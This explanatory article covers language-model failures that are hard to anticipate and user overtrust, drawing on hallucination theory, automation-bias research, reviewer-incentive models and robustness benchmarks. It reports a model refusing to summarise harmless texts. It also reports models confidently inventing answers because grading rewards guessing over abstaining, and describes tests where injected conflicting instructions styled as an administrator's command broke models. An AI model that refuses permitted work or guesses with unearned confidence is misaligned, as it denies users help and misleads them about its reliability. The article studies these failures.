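# Hard-to-Anticipate Failures of Language Models and User Overtrust

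## What counts as a hard-to-anticipate failure, and what overtrust is

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them for homework, medical questions, legal drafting and computer code. The models make mistakes, often on questions that look no harder than ones the same model answers correctly, and the wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones. A *hard-to-anticipate failure* is a wrong or unwanted output on an input where the user or the developer had no particular reason to expect one. *Overtrust* is a person's belief that a model is more reliable than it is on the task at hand.

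The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings when the prediction is inaccurate. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers then usually add *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people rate outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that can be verified as correct.

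Language models produce false statements by the same process as true ones. Next-word prediction doesn't force a change of style where the training data were thin, so an invented court case gets the same tidy citation as a real one. Developers can train models to express doubt, but human raters can't mark down errors they miss. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that models present fabricated content in the same fluent, often confident language as fact. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that users tend to take fluency and length as signs of accuracy.

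Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on another. Language models can perform well on some tasks and fail on others that look similar or easier, a pattern researchers call *jaggedness*. A person who can solve graduate-level physics problems can almost certainly count the items in a list, but a user who assumes the same of a language model will sometimes be wrong.

### Three questions about a failure

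How much harm a failure does depends a good deal on whether the user can foresee that the model will fail on a given input, whether the user can tell from the output that it has failed, and whether the developer can foresee the failure before release. These three factors vary independently, as some invented examples show.

| Invented example | Can the user foresee it? | Can the user see it in the output? | Can the developer foresee it? |
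|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to summarise a harmless email from a landlord | No | Yes, at once | Yes, by testing harmless emails |
| A reply about a child's medicine gives double the right dose, laid out like the leaflet | No | No | Only in general: some doses will be wrong |
| A student asks for ten references on an obscure subject, aware that models invent some | Yes | No, the invented ones look real | Yes |
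| A model makes more factual errors in Welsh; the developer has measured this and told nobody | No | No | Yes |
| After an update, a model answers an English question in Chinese | No | Yes, at once | No |

The refusal delays the user by a minute. The wrong dose is a *silent failure*, meaning that an ordinary user would see no sign of it in the output. A pharmacist would notice it, so whether a failure is silent depends partly on the reader. The student has been adequately warned but still has to look up all ten references. The Welsh speakers lack only information that the developer already has.

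Researchers can count silent failures separately from visible ones. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, did this with small models that turn a pizza order in ordinary speech into a structured record for software. Each of 1,357 test orders ended in one of four ways: correct, silently wrong (well-formed but incorrect), unparseable (the output broke the rules of the format) or refused. Software can catch an unparseable record or a refusal and ask the customer again, but it accepts a silently wrong record. When the larger of the two models wrote its records in a bracketed notation, it got 85.8% of orders right and 10.3% silently wrong. When it wrote the same content in plain words, the figures were 87.5% and 4.5%. Accuracy rose only slightly, but silent errors fell by more than half, partly because more of the failures broke the format and became visible. A model's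 overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of its errors will go unnoticed.

Free-form answers have no format for software to check, so any visible sign of an error has to be in the wording. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. When asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that does not exist, the model confidently invented an answer to 69% of them. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, a failure that any user would see. They then trained a classifier to separate right from wrong among 3,019 high-confidence short answers (858 right, 2,161 wrong), using 15 features visible to a user, including length, readability and hedging. The classifier reached an *AUROC* of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC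 is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case (here, a right answer) above a random negative one. This was one small model, and a reader who knows the subject could do better than a classifier that looks only at surface features, but a reader who does not know it has very little to help them spot a wrong answer.

Developers may anticipate a failure only in part, knowing that a model will get some doses wrong but not which drugs or questions will be affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers often cannot anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real use. A user of an earlier version of the pizza models had asked for "a pizza with cheese, wait no cheese, only tomato sauce", and the model recorded both cheese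 and no cheese, because its training data contained no orders in which the customer changes course. Ahmed and colleagues added such orders to the training data, and all 60 models that they trained on the full data then handled that sentence correctly. The change fixed only some of the related failures. On 600 other orders, with correction phrases that were not in the training data, the larger model got only 63% to 75% exactly right, depending on the format.

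### Trust, reliance and where the ideas come from

Psychologists and engineers developed most of the vocabulary of misplaced trust long before chatbots, while studying autopilots, power plants and factory controls. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named overreliance on automation "misuse", and "disuse" has become the usual word for rejecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

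Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Overreliance is acting on a model's output when it is wrong. Overtrust makes overreliance more likely, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. For example, an employee with ten minutes before a deadline may paste in an answer that he half doubts.

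*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students' behaviour did not match their beliefs about a computer aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights, about half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid gave correct directions 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was about 82%, so if anything they trusted it too little. Yet when the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, they followed it in an average of 3.92 cases out of 6.

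Skitka calls this a commission error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of 6 unannounced events, while students who had no aid and had been watching for themselves missed 0.18. Together, the two errors make up *automation bias*. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline pilots in *Automation bias* and attributed it to people using automated cues in place of their own search for information. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

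Expertise gives limited protection against automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in both novices and experts, and training and instructions did not prevent it. In medicine, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a tradeoff similar to Skitka's. Correct advice from prescribing software cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%.

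This older account only partly fits language models. An autopilot does one job, and the pilot can check it against gauges. A chatbot can respond to almost any request, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this breadth encourages the illusion that it is competent at everything. Its answers can also be partly right or a matter of opinion, which makes it harder to tell when someone has relied on it too much.

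### Calibrated trust, in an invented example

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often the model is right, both overall and from case to case. Matching it case by case is much harder. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right and 50 wrong.

Anna trusts every answer at 95%. Ben trusts 900 of the answers at 99% and the other 100 at 59%. He judges well: 891 of the 900 are right, and 59 of the 100. His average trust is also 95%. Researchers often measure miscalibration by expected calibration error, for which they sort answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size:

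ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Anna and Ben both have a calibration error of zero, the best possible score. Suppose each has time to check 100 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. Anna has no reason to pick one answer over another, so she checks at random and finds about 5 of the 50 errors. Ben checks the 100 answers he doubts and finds 41. Unlike calibration error, AUROC reflects this difference, at 0.5 for Anna and about 0.88 for Ben.

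A third user, Cara, trusts every answer at 99%, which overtrusts the model by four percentage points. If she learned its true accuracy, she would trust it as Anna does, but she would catch no more errors with the same number of checks. Ben's trust has two properties that Anna's lacks, which Lee and See call *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole.

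One yardstick for how much better real users could do is the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer. Researchers can often read this out, but users normally never see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the confidence of people who read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader gives it 0.95. The *discrimination gap* is how much worse people are than the model's own confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In these experiments, people scored an AUROC of about 0.6 and the models' confidence scored 0.75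 to 0.78. This internal confidence differs from the confidence a model states in words. The Apple model that Pandey and colleagues audited stated a confidence of about 99% on average, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical argument can show that certain errors must follow from stated assumptions about training data or scoring rules, but how often a given product errs has to be measured. In a controlled test, a researcher changes one thing at a time, such as the wording of a question, and can trace a failure to that change. The failure rate applies to the test items, which may differ considerably from what people ask at home.

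*Red-teaming* is deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. People can do it by hand or with an *investigator agent*, a language model trained or instructed to find inputs that bring out a given behaviour in another model. Finding one such input shows that the failure exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. A search that finds no failures may have missed them.

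Many studies that try to predict model failures use an *assessor*, a separate predictor that estimates, without seeing the model's answer, whether the model will get a given item right. If an assessor succeeds, the failures were predictable, though perhaps not from anything a user could see in the question.

In experiments on users, the experimenter knows which answers are wrong and can compute the *override rate*, the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects or corrects. Someone who rejects everything scores 100%, so the override rate has to be read alongside the acceptance rate for right answers. A person may also accept an answer because they already agreed with it, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, so some experimenters first record people's own answers and then count how many switch. Similarly, a randomised trial of a remedy can show that a warning changed people's behaviour, but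 if the warning made them doubt every answer equally, it did not help them find the wrong ones.

Records from deployed systems contain failures that happened to real people but omit those nobody noticed, so a count of reported incidents is a minimum. Testing a developer's foresight directly requires writing down a forecast before release and comparing it with what happens. One way to make such a forecast is *deployment simulation*, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how it will behave after release. However, past conversations may not contain the requests a new model attracts, and a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of ten thousand.

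## Theory: why models guess confidently and why rare errors go unchecked

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under stated assumptions, a language model trained only on true sentences will still produce some false ones. They refined the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. They use *hallucination* to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

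### Why pre-training leaves errors behind

The proof connects writing a text with judging whether a finished text is valid, which seems easier. It starts from a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and assumes that every training text is valid. The model gives each text a probability, which is how often it would write that text.

Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. To use the model as a judge, count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. How often this judge is wrong puts a floor under how often the model writes errors:

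error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises in both of the ways the judge can go wrong. First, it may accept an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. Second, the judge may reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. Suppose such texts make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its probability on texts below the 1/E threshold. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of that, so nearly all of the 10% goes to errors,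 which is about twice the 5% of the test that the judge wrongly rejects.

Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to make that correction.

The same bound holds for questions and answers, except that V/E becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the judge misclassifies 10% of the test, the model answers wrongly at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ.

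How well the judge does depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does, so a model can learn to recognise misspelled words it has never seen. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen exactly once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once (the *singleton rate*) estimates how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. For arbitrary facts, with N training examples and a probability of at least 99%:

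error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms lower that minimum to about 18% minus δ with 100 million training examples, and to about 8% minus δ with one million. The model could also memorise every fact that appeared once, in which case its errors would fall on facts absent from its training data.

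This pattern is consistent with how rarely models get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But the bound is only a minimum, and other causes add errors. For example, models are known for inventing references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned several times online. Models can also miscount letters. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1, but the model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

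A model can decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pre-training. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Its δ is large because it doesn't try to match the distribution of ordinary text, so the bound doesn't force it to make errors. A model doesn't need to be very capable to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary, gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can say so, while a model with some knowledge of it has to work out how confident it is. Training after pre-training could therefore remove most of these errors, and the second half of the argument is about why it hasn't.

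### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess. The same is true if it is only 1% sure. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above L/(1 + L).

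| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

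Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining.

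Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20% and right answers from 37% to 34%. Accuracy dropped for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix.

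A wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change when the model tries again, which gives some warning of an error. But a user who asks only once doesn't see that warning, and in this experiment between 9% and 20% of questions still got a wrong answer that the model had judged consistent.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. With the penalty stated, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty level. But stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough on its own. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

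The grading rules undeniably reward guessing, but the claim that leaderboards keep models guessing is an inference about how developers behave. Neither paper trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results. Search tools don't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing. Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that abstains well under stated rules may still guess in ordinary conversation. The next section covers measurements of how often current models do this.

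### Why users cannot see the weak places

A user who knows a model's overall error rate still has to work out which tasks it gets wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as a problem of missing information. It begins with the example of a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is unsafe, the 5-metre average makes the bridge look safe even though the average span the walker experiences is over the limit.

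In the full model, tasks lie along a line with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line as a random walk (Brownian motion), so answers to distant tasks tend to differ more. The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible estimate in between. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b on the other, the expected squared error is:

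error = a × b / (a + b)

This error is zero at a known point and highest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over a whole gap is a sixth of the length. If there are λ known points per unit of distance, the average gap is 1/λ long. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around it averages 2/λ. The average error a user meets is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of length 1/λ. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap would underestimate the average error by half, because it gives short and long gaps equal weight.

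Gans assumes that users can't see where a model's gaps are and know only its general quality, perhaps from a benchmark or anecdotes. One reason to accept this is that, as *Human Learning about AI* (2024) notes, two texts that look similar to a person may not be similar for an AI. A user who has seen a model succeed on one question may then expect it to succeed on a similar-looking one that lies in the middle of a gap. The paper also examines the hypothesis that people rely too much on what makes a task hard for humans when they predict how an AI will do.

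Suppose the density of known points is 1 and a user can tolerate a squared error of 0.3. The average error is 0.33, so a user who must use the model for every task or none should not use it. Yet Gans's formulas imply that the model is good enough on about 57% of tasks. A user who could see the local error would use the model on those tasks and skip the rest.

Doubling the density reduces the average error to 0.17 and the share of tasks beyond the user's tolerance from 43% to about 16%. More scale has helped a great deal. But the user who can't see the gaps now sensibly adopts the model and relies on it for everything, including the 16% of tasks where it isn't good enough. Like Anna's trust in the earlier example, this user's trust is right on average but doesn't help in finding errors.

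Scaling shrinks all the gaps in proportion, so their relative unevenness stays the same and the user's gap is still twice the average. Claims that jaggedness "survives" scaling are true in this sense, but the number of bad surprises falls for any fixed tolerance. To reduce the unevenness itself, a developer has to add knowledge where it is thinnest, because the benefit of one new known point grows with the square of the gap it splits. In the theoretical model, extra reasoning time limits the error in long gaps, but it takes longer each time, so a user needs to know which tasks call for it.

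Users can also learn from experience which tasks a model handles reliably. Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once, and faster in a narrow job with fixed templates. People who avoid tasks a model once failed may never find out that a newer version can do them.

Gans's model is a thought experiment, and he doesn't fit it to data. Real tasks don't lie on a line, and real training data cluster heavily, which would leave some regions weak even in a very large language model. Gans also assumes here that a new version is never worse than the old one at any task. If updates can make a language model worse at some tasks, users' past experience becomes misleading as well as incomplete. The central point requires only that reliability varies and that users can't observe the variation.

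### Why a reviewer stops checking

Organisations often respond to unpredictable errors by having a person review the output. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this gets harder to sustain as AI improves, and call the problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. A reviewer who cares only about pay will check an item if:

error rate × catch rate × reward > cost of checking

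The catch rate is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. Suppose a check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's effort and has a catch rate of 80%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reward for catching an error must be at least $2 / (0.1 × 0.8) = $25 for checking to be worth the effort. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reward must be at least $250.

Whether this is expensive for the employer depends on what exactly the reward is for. Take 1,000 items:

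| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80 | 8 |
| Reward needed | $25 | $250 |
| Total pay if the employer rewards each caught error | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total pay if the employer rewards each right final answer | $24,500 | $249,500 |

Rewarding caught errors costs the same in both cases, because the employer pays fewer rewards when errors are rarer. But the employer has to know which catches are real, or a reviewer could earn $250 by "correcting" a right answer. Rewarding right final answers is simpler, but then nearly all the money goes to answers the AI already got right.

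Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version for pay that depends on whether final answers are right. If pay rises linearly with the number of right answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Other rules, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, can't avoid this growth, but their proven minimum payment is much lower. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, that minimum grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate, so it only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative, so the employer can't fine the reviewer $250 for each missed error.

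Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same effect outside reviewing, in investment projects. In their model, better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker must be paid more to make an effort.

Not checking can be the right decision. If a check costs $2 and a missed error costs the employer $100, the check is worth $8 on average when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only $0.80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The paradox matters when the harm is large. If a missed error costs $10,000, a check is worth $80 to the employer even at a 1% error rate, but a reviewer without a suitable reward has no reason to make it. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, suggests that employers may then delay using the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even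 prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Checking becomes much cheaper if reviewers can tell where errors are likely, which Gans's users cannot do. Suppose that 9 of the 10 errors in the 1,000 items fall among 100 items that a reviewer can identify in advance. The error rate in that group is 9%, so a reward of about $28 per catch is enough. Checking those 100 items costs $200 of effort and finds 7.2 errors on average, while checking all 1,000 costs $2,000 and finds 8. The Wharton summary similarly concludes that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than one that is uniformly reliable.

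The argument assumes a reviewer who knows the error rate and responds only to money. Some people may keep checking out of professional pride or fear of blame, and others may stop for reasons unrelated to pay. Experiments with incentives, covered later with the trials of remedies, test how far real people behave this way.

### Rare errors and planted ones

The calculation so far keeps the catch rate at 80%, but the rate may fall as errors become rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare in visual inspection tasks, such as searching X-ray images of luggage. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It would make the paradox worse. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 50% at an error rate of 1%, the reward needed would rise from $250 to $400.

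The evidence for text is weaker. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on limiting how much AI-written material reaches human reviewers, states that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the effect in people reading text. Checking text also differs from screening luggage. A luggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, while a reader checking a legal summary may have to look something up before they can see an error. The effect could be smaller or larger for text, and the inspection findings don't show which.

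Naito also answers the objection that more accurate AI must make supervision easier. The number of missed errors is the number of items × the error rate × the share of errors that reviewers miss, and better AI can change all three. In an invented example, an office handles 1,000 documents with a 10% error rate, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they find 80 and miss 20. A better AI then cuts the error rate to 1%, but the office takes on 5,000 documents and the reviewers, now less attentive, catch only 20% of the errors, so they find 10 and miss 40. Recorded errors fall from 80 to 10, which looks like an improvement, while missed errors double. If the workload had stayed at 1,000 documents, the reviewers would have missed only 8 errors, down from 20.

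Employers can also plant errors in the AI's output. Yin and colleagues propose planting them in a random fraction of items and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. Because the reviewer can't tell which items contain planted errors, they have a reason to check every item. If 5% of items contain a planted error and a check catches 80% of those errors, a bonus of 2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $50 makes checking worthwhile no matter how rarely the AI errs on its own. For 1,000 items, the employer pays for about 40 corrections, or $2,000. The employer already knows the right answer to each planted item, so nobody has to verify the corrections. If rarity is part of what makes reviewers inattentive, planted errors should also help by making errors more common.

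The scheme works only if planted errors look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output slightly or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Altered outputs may look artificial, and a reviewer who learns to recognise them can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Past mistakes look natural, but they are all mistakes that somebody noticed. An employer can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, so a reviewer who catches the planted errors may still miss a hard-to-anticipate error.

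## Controlled tests of models: simple, reworded and long tasks

A benchmark average can hide a model's weak spots, as Gans's bridge example shows. Researchers have therefore built tests to find them directly. They take tasks with known answers and remove the faulty ones, reword the tasks, or combine them into longer ones. Developers replace models every few months, so each result below applies only to the models tested at the time.

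### Simple tasks with the faulty questions removed

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, assuming that most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several leading models questions from fifteen popular benchmarks covering school mathematics, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and images. When any model disagreed with the official answer, the researchers inspected the question by hand, then kept it, corrected its answer or removed it. They call the cleaned sets *platinum benchmarks*, on which a perfect score should be possible.

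The researchers removed 26 faulty questions and corrected one in a set of 300 from GSM8K, a well-known collection of grade-school word problems. One of the removed problems mentioned ten cattle stalls at the start but twenty at the end. Faulty questions explained only about half of the models' errors on GSM8K, and the rest were real mistakes.

The researchers tested 24 model versions available by early 2025 and concluded that almost every model still made errors on almost every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. However, the best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, made no errors on ten of the fifteen benchmarks and only two on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions. Mistral Small, the weakest model, made 19 errors on those questions.

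Few users would expect some of the errors. One question describes a person who stirred coffee with a pen, which "turned out to be a bad idea, because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added one to the result of a division that had no remainder. In a problem about seating 4,422 students on buses with 6 seats each, it correctly calculated 737 buses, remarked that a fraction of a bus is impossible, and rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. A user could hardly foresee that, because they would have to know the answer to tell whether it was prime.

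In the bus problem, the written working showed the error, so a reader could have caught it there but not from "738" alone.

The counts are out of date as a guide to current models, because much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, and the more capable models in the test already made fewer errors. Faulty answer keys are still a problem, including in a test of AI agents described below.

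### The same task in different words

A model can also succeed at a task worded one way and fail when the wording changes. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies this as a robustness problem, in which performance looks adequate until a small change shows that it is unstable.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still follow an instruction when its wording or details change. It uses IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". A language model wrote nine variants of each instruction. Three reword it, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change the task or a detail of the requirement, such as asking for around 450 words. The tested model gets credit for an instruction only if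 it satisfies the original and all nine variants.

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how many instructions they get right in every version. Suppose a model attempts 100 instructions in ten versions each and gets 40 of the 1,000 answers wrong, for an accuracy of 96%. If all 40 errors fall on four instructions, the model gets every version of the other 96 right. If each error falls on a different instruction, it gets every version right for only 60. If errors occur at random, that number is about 100 × 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66. A user can learn to avoid four instructions that always fail, but can't plan around errors that depend on small details of phrasing.

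OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the 46 models. It satisfied 95.9% of the original instructions, but it satisfied all ten versions for only 78.4% of them. Randomly spread errors would have brought that figure down to about 66%, so GPT-5's errors clustered to some extent on the same instructions. For 17.5% of the instructions, it succeeded with the original but failed at least one variant. Even on just the original plus three rewordings, it scored 90.4%, and on the original plus three versions with changed tasks or details, it scored 88.7%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% on the originals to 22.2% on all ten versions.

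In a pilot experiment with another small model, Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues changed only the requested word limit. Raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures.

Wording may not explain the whole drop. The measure uses one answer per version, and testers generally can't turn off randomness in reasoning models such as GPT-5, so GPT-5 might also have failed some of these instructions on a second try with the original wording. The test also checks only the format of an answer, not its quality. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and newer models from the same developer tended to do better in this study.

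*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) varied both the type and the strength of changes to test problems. It turned the 100 grade-school problems used to build an earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, into 4,473 altered versions at five levels of strength. Six types of change leave the correct answer the same: paraphrasing, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. A model's *collapse point* is the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the unaltered problems right, so its threshold was 78.4%.

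o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed only at the highest level of conflicting instructions, where the added text is made to look like a command from an administrator. They did not collapse at even the highest levels of paraphrasing, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background. GPT-4o mini, an older model, collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. Earlier research on the same problems found that a single added clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%, so stronger models no longer have much of this weakness.

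The models did much worse when Golsefid made the problems impossible to answer, so that the right response was to refuse or point out the flaw.

| Why the question has no answer | Share of questions where the model recognised this |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It relies on fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| It depends on something nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| It concerns something made up | 33–67% |
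| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

When a problem had an impossible premise, the models usually did the arithmetic anyway and returned a number. Phi-4-mini was the best at noticing such premises, although it was by far the weakest of the four at ordinary problems. Human graders need to check these results, because Golsefid graded the responses with GPT-4o mini, which was one of the three models that almost never noticed an impossible premise. All four models were also already old when the study appeared in August 2026.

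### Facts a model does not know

Factual questions allow a cleaner test of what current models do at the edge of their knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing firm updated in October 2026, covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

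The leading models differ widely on it. In late October 2026, the firm reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The benchmark's page lists 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

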